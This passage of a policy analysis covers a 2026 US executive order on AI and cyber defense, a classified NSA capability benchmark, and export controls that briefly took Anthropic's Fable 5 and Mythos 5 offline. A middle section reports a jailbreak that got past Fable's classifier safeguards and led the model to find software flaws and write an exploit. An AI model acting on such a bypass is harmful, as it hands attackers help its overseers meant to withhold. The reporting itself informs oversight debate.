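The internet comparison is a stronger argument against a general license for AI models than against a review limited to hacking. Few of the useful applications Londono wanted to protect depend on a model's ability to break into computers. Programming and hacking skills overlap, however, so a review could still delay a good coding model. The voluntary tests he proposed at CAISI were also close to the framework Trump had just declined to sign. His warning about panic is harder to answer, because in six weeks the White House had considered options ranging from early access to something like drug approval. A government can reduce that uncertainty by deciding in advance how capable a model must be before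 officials review it, and the June order included such a threshold.

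## The executive order of June 2026 on advanced AI and cyber defense

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, twelve days after he called off the first signing. Most of the order concerns defending computer systems, and only the third of its five sections deals with new AI models. The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins by crediting America's lead in AI to its talent and to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Trump then acknowledges that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations".

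The order never uses the word "safety", although the White House had used it in April after the meeting with Amodei. This omission is what one would expect if officials accepted hacking as a risk because it let them avoid claims about catastrophe. The order doesn't name China either, and refers only to external threats, criminals and unnamed adversaries who steal American technology.

### Repairing systems faster

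Section 2 requires a series of security improvements, most of them within 30 days. The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for classified and military networks, had to "prioritize" the defense of those networks through "appropriate and expeditious action". The Pentagon, which the order calls the Department of War, got the same instruction for its own systems, and the wording is so vague that almost any activity would satisfy it.

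Trump ordered CISA to issue binding directives to civilian agencies, expand services that use AI for defense, and help state and local authorities and infrastructure operators get security tools, including the most capable AI models "where appropriate". The order's examples of operators are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, almost the same small-town institutions that Vance had worried about on his call with AI executives.

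Eight days after the signing, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which makes federal agencies fix their most dangerous vulnerabilities first and lets them put off the rest. The urgency of a repair depends on four things:

- whether the affected system is exposed to the internet
- whether attackers are already known to have exploited the flaw
- whether an attacker could automate the exploit
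- how much damage or control a successful attack would bring

When a flaw meets all four conditions, an agency has three days to fix it and must also check whether anyone has already broken in, CyberScoop reported. Agencies had 60 days to change how they handle ordinary flaws and 180 days, until December 7, to start meeting the new deadlines. CISA justified the urgency by saying that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks on people who haven't installed it. Attackers can use a patch to find the faulty code, and a capable model can then quickly write an exploit for it.

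The old remote-access tool at the hypothetical water utility could easily meet all four conditions. A federal agency with the same tool would have a three-day deadline, but the utility has none, because the directive binds only federal civilian agencies. The directive affects some private companies indirectly. Agencies must review their contracts with companies that run systems for them, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for federal use, made matching rules compulsory by December 7. Enforcement may be weak even inside the government. SecurityWeek reported that CISA's 2021 directive on known exploited flaws also had deadlines, but no penalty for agencies that missed them.

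The order provides no new money for small operators. It asks the White House budget office to look for existing grants, but only for applicants who are developing AI tools to detect vulnerabilities. A small utility might therefore get a better scanner but still have only one employee to install the fixes, who also handles billing and phone calls.

### The Treasury's clearinghouse

When many organizations have models that can find flaws, they will tend to scan the same popular software and send reports to the same few people. A volunteer who maintains a widely used code library may receive 40 reports in a week, half of them duplicates and several wrong. Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse that would divide up the scanning, confirm which flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. AI companies and infrastructure operators could choose whether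 to join.

The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle. It credited the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon, and said they were using "the existing authorities and resources of the federal government". The announcement said Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities, but gave no figures. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) pointed out that the White House hadn't explained how companies would join, how the clearinghouse would fit with existing information-sharing bodies, or how it would protect sensitive reports.

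That last omission matters because a collection of confirmed, unpatched flaws would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service that stole it. It would also be useful to the NSA, which is among the agencies the Treasury has to consult. The order calls for the flaws to be repaired, which is evidence against the theory that the government mainly wanted hacking capability for its own use. But it contains no rule to stop the NSA from using a flaw before it is patched.

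### A benchmark only the government can see

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA until August 1 to develop a classified process for benchmarking "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides whether a model meets that threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and Pentagon officials.

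Public tests such as ExploitBench and AISI's simulated networks suggest what the benchmark might contain, but the government has disclosed neither the tasks nor the passing mark. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) mostly criticizes the order but accepts that a secret benchmark prevents adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. If the questions were published, developers could also train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make its score meaningless.

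The drawback is that a developer can't easily tell in advance whether its model will be covered. Under Biden's order, a company could count the operations in a planned training run and compare them with 10²⁶. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) thinks a developer should be able to predict before training ends whether the government will review its model. She doesn't defend computing power as a measure of danger, though. A company can design a run to stay just under the limit, better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same computation, and additional training that takes little computation can change what a finished model can do.

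De Mooy would use a public threshold for computing power or capability as a first screen and keep the detailed hacking tests secret. Export controls have worked this way for decades, with the government publishing limits such as the bit length of encryption, so companies knew when the rules applied, and classifying its assessment methods. Her proposal would do little to weaken security because an adversary learns almost nothing useful from knowing that large models are tested.

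The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects instead that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. If the tests are faulty, no outside expert is in a position to notice. The federation proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centers already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. But they depend on Pentagon money, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the NSA.

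### Thirty days before what?

Under the order, the government's early access to a model begins up to 30 days before developers plan to give the model to "other trusted partners". Many accounts get this slightly wrong. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* describes it as access up to 30 days before companies release their models, and The Next Web described the signed order in much the same way.

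A trusted partner is an organization that gets a powerful model before its general release, as the members of Project Glasswing got Mythos Preview. The government's window therefore closes when the partners get access. The public may get the model that same day or months later, and the order sets no deadline for general release. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, read the clause correctly in its reaction to the order.

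A hypothetical developer could go through the process like this:

1. On September 1 the developer asks the government whether a model still in training is likely to be covered. The NSA runs the benchmark on an early version, and on September 21 its director designates the model.
2. On October 1 the developer gives the government access, under an agreement that protects its trade secrets and limits what officials may do with the model. During the month, the developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.
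3. On October 31, after the full 30 days, the partners get the model. They include a browser maker, a large bank and the company that sells the water utility its pump controls. They spend four weeks finding and repairing flaws in their own products.
4. On November 28 the developer releases the model to everyone.

The model's general release comes 58 days after the government first gets access and 88 days after the first inquiry. Under the mistaken reading, the public would have received the model on October 31. Only the 30 days in October are based on the order's text, which sets no time limit for the designation or the partners' turn.

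The developer could also have left at any stage, and it would have faced no penalty under the order for never making the inquiry. The framework could therefore delay a release by several months or not at all, depending on what companies agree to.

### Thirty days or ninety

The draft that Trump refused to sign in May had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware, and the final order cut it to 30 days. The Next Web described the draft's review as mandatory, but people who knew the draft had told Nextgov that the framework was voluntary. The Next Web and Nextgov's sources may have seen different versions.

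The difference between a 30-day and a 90-day delay is large for this industry. Epoch AI keeps an index of general capability that combines many benchmarks, and the median model to lead it has stayed in front for about 49 days. If one developer delayed a new leading model for the government by 30 days and its rivals delayed nothing, the model would still lead for 19 days. After a 90-day delay it would never lead, because a better model would have come out 41 days before its release.

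The longer window looks ruinous in that calculation because it assumes that only one company waits. If every leading American developer delays for 90 days, each new model arrives 90 days late but still leads for 49 days. The companies then lose ground only to developers outside the review, in practice the Chinese ones. NIST estimated in the summer that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems. A 90-day delay would therefore have left American companies about one month ahead, while a 30-day delay leaves them about three months ahead. A president worried about the lead over China had some reason to prefer the shorter window, though the lead would have survived the longer one if every company had taken part.

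The choice between 30 and 90 days for the government's window matters less to defenders than how long software makers and infrastructure companies have a model before everyone else, which the order doesn't specify. Officials learn what the model can do during the government's window, but most of the repairs have to wait until those companies have it. Two weeks would be too short for many of them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, software makers had repaired almost none of the flaws the model had found.

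### What the licensing clause rules out

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that it does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says this firmly rules out an FDA for AI, an idea Hassett had floated in May. But the center also thinks the benchmark provides a basis for a compulsory system, because a government needs a way to recognize dangerous models before it can restrict them.

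The clause is only an instruction about how to read one section of the order. It takes no power away from any agency, and section 5 adds that the order doesn't impair authority that agencies already have by law. Some lawyers have made the clause sound broader. For example, the National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* calls it "an explicit prohibition on mandatory AI licensing".

Trump also gave up little by including it. Just Security explained that he couldn't lawfully have created a licensing system without getting a new law from Congress or relying on an existing statute, which the order doesn't do. The word "voluntary" reflected this legal limit as well as a political promise.

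On June 12, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models out of public use. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the administration's actions "a stark contradiction" of the disclaimer. The actions did not legally contradict it, because the department used a separate power that section 3 did not mention. Still, a developer that had read the disclaimer as a promise that it could release its models freely would have felt misled.

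This criticism came both from the left and from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank much friendlier to the administration's technology policy. The foundation's commentary *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the program "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Its author had made that argument when Trump signed the order and considered it proven by June 26. Lawyers had been more cautious. Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that companies might come to feel obliged to take part in the review windows, the partner system and the clearinghouse, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) wondered whether the government would use early access to extract concessions.

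This could happen without any new rule. A hospital buying an AI system may ask whether the NSA has tested it, and an insurer may charge more if it hasn't. Consumer Finance Monitor expected that bank regulators might eventually mention Gold Eagle in their cybersecurity guidance. If they did, a bank that had stayed out would have to explain why to its examiners.

### Old crimes, new tools

Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers. It creates no new offense. The statutes it lists cover identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud, and prosecutors used all of them against hackers long before language models existed.

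This section applies to anyone who breaks American law with an AI system, so the rivalry with China doesn't explain it well. It covers both a spy in Beijing who uses DeepSeek and an extortionist in Ohio who uses Claude, and the extortionist is much easier to arrest. The section also names the use of "AI agents" to get data unlawfully. That wording fits a person who sends an agent to steal something, but it fits less well when an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to attack, because the main computer-crime offenses generally require prosecutors to show that a person acted knowingly or intentionally.

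### One danger out of three

Of the three dangers in Biden's definition, only hacking counts toward Trump's threshold. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at finding software flaws would not be a covered frontier model.

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers that count | Mass-casualty weapons, hacking, evasion of human control | Hacking |
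| How a company knows it is covered | Computing power used in training, as an interim measure | A classified benchmark |
| What the company does | Reports plans and test results, by law | Gives the government access, if it chooses |
| Who is in charge | The Commerce Department | The NSA director decides which models are covered |

Officials may have left out the other two dangers because they thought only hacking deserved a review. Or hacking may have been all that the administration's factions and the companies could agree on. The drafting history somewhat supports the second explanation. Trump had refused a version he thought might slow American companies, and the version he signed had a shorter window and a clause saying it required no license. Officials who had fought over a 90-day window would not have wanted to reopen the text to add pathogens.

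But resistance from industry can't be the whole explanation. The framework is voluntary, and the largest developers already test whether their models can help with biological weapons, so adding that danger to the benchmark would have been a small burden. The administration did not object in principle to such tests either. In 2025 it had told CAISI to carry them out, and the agreement it signed with six companies in September 2026 named biosecurity and chemical threats alongside cybersecurity.

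The choice of agency offers a simpler explanation for the narrow threshold. If the White House first decided that the NSA should run the benchmark, the NSA would naturally test for what it understood. A test of biological risk needs people who know how laboratories work, and they are mostly in the Energy Department, the National Institutes of Health and the developers' own teams. The order gives none of them a named role in the benchmark. But officials may have first chosen hacking as the danger and then picked the NSA to measure it, in which case Mythos is the obvious reason for the narrow threshold. The order doesn't show which decision came first.

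By contrast, the administration had never listed loss of control as a danger in any of its main AI documents, so leaving it out of the benchmark required no new decision.

Later events provide a modest test of whether demonstrating a risk is enough to change policy. CBS News reported that in September Anthropic disclosed it had shut down several efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have contributed to biological weapons. The order's threshold, set in response to Mythos, did not change afterward. However, officials could reasonably have demanded better evidence, because an attempt that a company stopped is much less convincing than a working exploit.

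### Who got the work

If governments that oppose broad AI regulation accepted AI-enabled hacking as a risk because it fitted the work of existing agencies, we would expect the order to give most of its tasks to bodies that already did similar work under existing powers.

| Task | Lead | Existing power or practice |
|---|---|---|
| Defend classified and military networks | Committee on National Security Systems; the Pentagon | Authority over those networks |
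| Defend civilian federal systems | CISA | Binding directives under federal information-security law |
| Coordinate scanning and repairs | Treasury | Voluntary cooperation with companies |
| Find money for AI detection tools | White House budget office | Existing grant programs |
| Hire security specialists | Office of Personnel Management | The existing Tech Force program |
| Prosecute AI-assisted hacking | Attorney general | Fraud and computer-crime statutes |
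| Run the benchmark | Treasury, NSA and CISA; the NSA director designates models | No statute named |
| Design early access for officials and partners | Treasury, NSA and CISA | No statute named; companies volunteer |

The first six rows mostly match the prediction. The best example is directive 26-04, which combined and revised two earlier directives from 2019 and 2021. It rests on a law that lets the Secretary of Homeland Security issue binding instructions to civilian agencies about the security of their systems, as CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) explains. CISA published it so soon after the signing that it had probably been writing it already. The administration could approve a shorter deadline for software repairs without forming an opinion about artificial intelligence.

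The last two rows, which contain the order's most important innovation, fit less well. Ropes & Gray called putting an intelligence agency in the lead role for evaluating commercial AI "a significant institutional choice." The NSA had the skills and had belonged to the TRAINS Taskforce since 2024, but it was not already designating American companies' unreleased products under a familiar statute. The agency's suitability explains why it could do the work, but not why the government thought the work was necessary.

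CISA is also in an awkward position, because the order gives it a part in nearly everything after the deep cuts that Fattahi had pointed out in March. It is to issue directives to civilian agencies, provide services to small operators, advise the Treasury on the clearinghouse, and share the work on the benchmark. Section 2 expands a hiring program for security specialists, which may help in time, but it doesn't promise CISA any of the recruits. If the government had accepted hacking as a frontier AI risk mainly because it trusted its existing agencies, it would probably have stopped weakening CISA before giving it more to do.

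The Treasury's lead is also surprising. It knows banks, which were the first companies the government warned about Mythos, but that doesn't obviously qualify it to coordinate repairs to operating systems and pump controls. In 2025 the Action Plan had given a similar job, a center for sharing information about AI threats, to the Department of Homeland Security. The most likely reason for the change is Bessent himself, after his dispute with Cairncross over the response to Mythos. The order puts Bessent's department in charge of the clearinghouse and lists it first among those responsible for the benchmark, who consult Cairncross as National Cyber Director.

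CAISI does not appear in the order. Its parent, NIST, has a consulting role in designing the benchmark and the framework, but it is not on the list of those to consult when the NSA director decides whether a particular model is covered. Yet in 2025 the White House had given CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks, and in May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models early.

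Part of the reason may be that the benchmark is classified, while Lutnick had put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations. De Mooy also mentions a more troubling report that the administration told CAISI, days after the signing, to stop publishing its assessments of models. If the report is right, the instruction had exceptions, because CAISI published its results on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July. A ban that applied only to American models would fit the pattern of CAISI's earlier publications, but no text of the instruction is public.

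CAISI still seems to have been involved in testing, although the NSA now had the authority to designate a model. When Altman told Axios in September that OpenAI had submitted its new model, Astra, for review, he said it was important to work closely with "the safety institutes in the U.S., the U.K. and elsewhere".

### A finished framework that nobody has published

The White House announced on August 3 that the voluntary framework was complete but declined to release it. The benchmark and thresholds were classified, but according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the framework itself was not, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Officials later showed the framework to selected technology companies but generally excluded smaller and open-source developers.

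In early September, more than 25 organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the AI review framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, Brad Carson's group, led the effort with the Center for Democracy and Technology. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports their argument that secrecy entrenches the largest developers while everyone else works without knowing the rules. Vance had warned in Paris about safety rules that favor established companies, but the administration had shown its own rules mainly to such companies.

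The rules may not burden small developers much, however. Semafor, citing Politico, reported that the vetting would cover only American developers' most capable products and exempt cheaper models. A small American developer would be at a disadvantage later, when its own model approached a threshold it had never seen, or when it wanted to be a trusted partner and didn't know how to apply. Limiting the vetting to American developers is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the government accepted the hacking risk as a threat from China, because a Chinese company could publish the weights of a model above the threshold without vetting while its American competitors waited.

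About 100 organizations already had early access to restricted models by August, according to De Mooy, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them. Early access to a model that finds flaws can earn a security company a lot of money and make a bank much safer. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, described a hypothetical in which the White House names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but excludes the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anyone has considered this, but without published criteria, an outsider who saw such a list couldn't show that it broke a rule. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organization does, such as running critical infrastructure, so that any applicant could judge its own chances.

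De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but she objects to a process that depends on officials' discretion. She wants a fixed maximum period after which the developer may release the model, written reasons for any restriction, and a way to appeal to another authority. She also wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. CBS News noted that neither the government nor the companies currently have to disclose the results of a review or even say that one took place. Hickok adds that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to Congress's auditors.

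A column in Semafor offered the main defense of the secrecy. It conceded that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, but argued that AI evaluation is less developed than the comparison implies. According to the column, no laboratory or agency can yet certify a model as safe, so the government has no reliable standard to hide. The framework instead lets the government learn about new capabilities early. That knowledge could be strategically valuable for "offensive cyber capabilities and defenses", and a government would want to keep it private anyway.

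This is a good argument for classifying test results, but a weak reason to withhold how long a review can last or what qualifies a trusted partner, since neither would help a foreign hacker. It also supports the theory that the state wanted the capability for its own use, and does so more openly than any official has, because it implies that giving American hackers an advantage is one of the review's purposes. The order requires only that early access be subject to protections, including conditions on "use". Those conditions are presumably in the framework, which nobody outside the preview can read.

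Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that by mid-October the administration still had not released the framework, and that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether it prevented American developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two criticisms are not independent, but no one disputed that the framework was unpublished.

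That autumn, Trump told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but he did not amend the June order. The renaming order doesn't require changes to earlier presidential actions, according to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026). Officials later met the companies that had signed the September accord and set dates for its audits and internal controls. The White House's statement about the meeting, relayed in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, covers board committees, auditors and cryptography but doesn't mention the June framework.

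## Export controls on Anthropic's models and the restricted release of GPT-5.6

On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of new AI models, Commerce Secretary Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license to let foreigners use two of its models. Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later, OpenAI kept its new models from the general public at the government's request. The voluntary framework Trump had ordered wasn't ready, and no published rule defined when a model was too dangerous to sell.

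### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against helping hackers and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

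A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of Fable's release several times beforehand and that nobody had objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government and Britain's AISI had also helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

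| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 11, evening | Amazon tells officials that its researchers got around Fable's safeguards |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Lutnick's letter arrives; users lose Fable by about 10 p.m. |
| June 15 | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
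| June 26 | Lutnick lets a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | Lutnick lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access |

The public therefore went without Fable for 18 full days, from June 13 to June 30, plus parts of June 12 and July 1. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) rounds this down to two weeks, which is about right for the American organizations that regained Mythos 5 early. On June 30, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its other Glasswing partners, American and foreign.

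### How a letter can stop a model

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers American export controls, usually works from a public list of which goods, software and technologies need a license for which countries. BIS can bypass the list by sending a company an is-informed letter, which tells it in confidence that it now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no public notice or comment. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the government had used export controls against a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

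Bloomberg saw Lutnick's letter, and its report appears in News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for a license before providing either model abroad or to any foreign person anywhere, or face criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick explained how to apply but not why the restrictions were necessary.

He cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a BIS rule against exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

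The word "export" covers more than shipping something abroad. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, it also includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the rule calls a "deemed export". The law treats the release as if the company had sent the technology to that person's home country. A foreign person here means someone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Three hypothetical users of the models show how far this reaches:

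- **A customer in Paris** sends Fable a question and gets an answer from Anthropic's servers. Lutnick treated this access as an export of the model. His letter covered every destination, so a French company needed the same license as a Russian one.
- **An engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco** is an Indian citizen on a work visa. Nothing she does sends the model out of California, but giving her access counts as a deemed export to India. A colleague at the next desk who has a green card isn't a foreign person and could legally carry on.
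- **A US citizen in Ohio** also had every legal right to keep using Fable. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An Ohio address and an American credit card look the same whether they belong to a citizen or to a Japanese student at the state university.

Anthropic could avoid the penalties only by cutting off all three. Officials very probably expected this, because they had spent that Friday asking the company to withdraw the model altogether. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that they wanted to block Fable for everyone and used export law to do it. The law gave Lutnick no direct power over which models Americans could use, but he blocked their access anyway by restricting access for foreigners, whom Anthropic couldn't tell apart from Americans.

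### Is using a model an export?

The legal theory is weakest for remote users, such as the customer in Paris. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the customer gets no technology or source code, and Mayer Brown points out that businesses have relied on that advice ever since. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

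The engineer's case depends on her job. If she works with the model's weights, she handles the technology itself. Weights are the trained numbers that make up the model, and Rozenshtein considers them the part the law most clearly fits. He also notes that banning such people might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. If she only types questions, she sees no more of the model than the customer does. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat such an exchange as a release of the model's technology. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology alone doesn't count as a release.

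Commerce would most likely reply that access lets foreign companies distill a model, a danger Anthropic has often warned about. But in a closely parallel case, the export rules exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule, even though a determined engineer can work backward from it to the source code. Rozenshtein suggests a different theory, under which the exports are the model's dangerous answers, such as information needed to carry out a cyberattack. That theory would fit the worry about hacking better, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models and didn't mention particular answers.

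Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable and had employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company would also seek an injunction. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later. In the parts of his June 30 letter that Bloomberg quoted, he credited Anthropic's promises and did not withdraw any claim about the government's powers.

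The order is strong evidence against the idea that rivalry with China made the hacking risk acceptable. Anthropic was already blocking users in adversary countries, according to Axios, so the new burden fell on allies, foreign employees and, in practice, Americans. Officials could answer that Chinese hackers use accounts in friendly countries, which is a good reason to check accounts more carefully but hardly a reason to require a license for every customer in a country such as France.

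Agency fit is a better explanation, because BIS already existed and its letter needed no new law or consultation. But the law it used fitted the problem badly, and officials seem to have cared more about having a power they could use the same day than about whether it was the right one.

### Amazon's report and Anthropic's answer

The dispute was about a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found. It bypassed Fable's safeguards and led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told officials about it himself, according to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026). Amazon was an odd source for the complaint because it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies also contacted officials that Thursday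 evening and Friday morning.

Lutnick's letter gave no reasons, so the government's case comes from interviews and social media. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were "hardened", perhaps within a few weeks (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)). David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Axios, Sacks had secured the language in the June order that avoided licensing.

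Other officials complained mainly about Anthropic's attitude. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes one who blamed the company's "recklessness". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the ban would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access. If so, the government was partly responding to how Anthropic behaved on the phone, and a more deferential company might have kept the same model on sale.

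Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow. In a June 12 statement, it said the flaws were minor and previously known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It later reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all found the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models, could also write the one demonstration exploit. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* (2026) reported that dozens of security specialists had signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban.

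Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. But others can easily check the claim because they can use the models it concerns, and Amazon was well placed to contradict it. Amazon declined to discuss details and later joined Anthropic in drafting a common scale for judging jailbreaks.

The two sides could disagree so sharply because a safeguard can fail without releasing anything dangerous. Fable relied partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic had deliberately set them to block many borderline requests that were probably harmless. A jailbreak that gets such a request through is a real failure of the safeguard, but the user may gain only help that other models give freely. A universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of dangerous behavior, would be much more serious, but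 nobody had reported one for Fable.

Officials who heard about the finding on a Thursday night couldn't be sure which kind it was. If the safeguards had truly failed, any of the hundreds of millions of people who could use Fable might have got something close to Mythos. Asking for a short pause was reasonable. Keeping the ban for 18 days is harder to defend, and applying it to Mythos 5 is harder still. The Glasswing partners already had that model with fewer safeguards, so a failure in Fable's safeguards gave them nothing new. They were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws, and the ban took it away from them.

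The episode also complicates the explanation that the government acts on demonstrated capability. If it had acted only on what a model had been shown to do, it should have sent a letter about GPT-5.5 too, because that model could do everything in Amazon's report. An official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. The government was therefore worried about what Fable might do if its safeguards failed completely. AISI's April test of Mythos Preview gave some support to that worry, but Amazon's report added little.

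### The terms of the release

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also makes Fable refuse more innocent requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the Commerce Department's testers thought well of the old safeguards, which the department's secretary had considered too weak to leave in place.

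The Commerce Department lifted the controls in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on June 26 Lutnick exempted organizations named in an annex to his letter, after his department had assessed the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, who could then use Mythos 5 again. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place until June 30, when Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

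Anthropic published its own list of commitments. It would give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, set aside computing power for government testing and join the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws. Trump's June order had asked companies to do some of these things voluntarily, but Anthropic made its promises while the government was keeping Anthropic's best product off the market. The company said the list partly reflected work it was already doing, but outsiders can't tell how much it would have offered without that restriction.

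### GPT-5.6 Sol

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced Sol, its most capable model, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had shown the government its plans and, "at their request", was starting the release with a small group of trusted partners. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) attributes the request to the White House.

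OpenAI did not say how many partners there were or when the preview would end, but it planned a general release "in the coming weeks". Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the list would grow the following week and that people would spend two more weeks testing the safeguards before the general release.

Accounts of the government's role also differ. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were participating. It told Fortune that it sent names and got feedback. But according to Ghaffary and Eastland, Altman said the administration had approved the partners. OpenAI still chose its own customers if it was only informing officials, but if officials could reject a partner, they were deciding which American companies could buy an American product, and no one has identified a statute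 that authorizes this.

OpenAI cooperated but said it didn't want this kind of government access process to become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It described the preview as a short-term step while it helped officials develop a "repeatable process" under the June order.

OpenAI presented its cooperation as voluntary, and the law did not require it. But two weeks earlier, Anthropic had refused a similar request and lost its two best models that night. This put clear pressure on OpenAI without the government needing to mention it. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since it had limited access to a powerful cyber model before.

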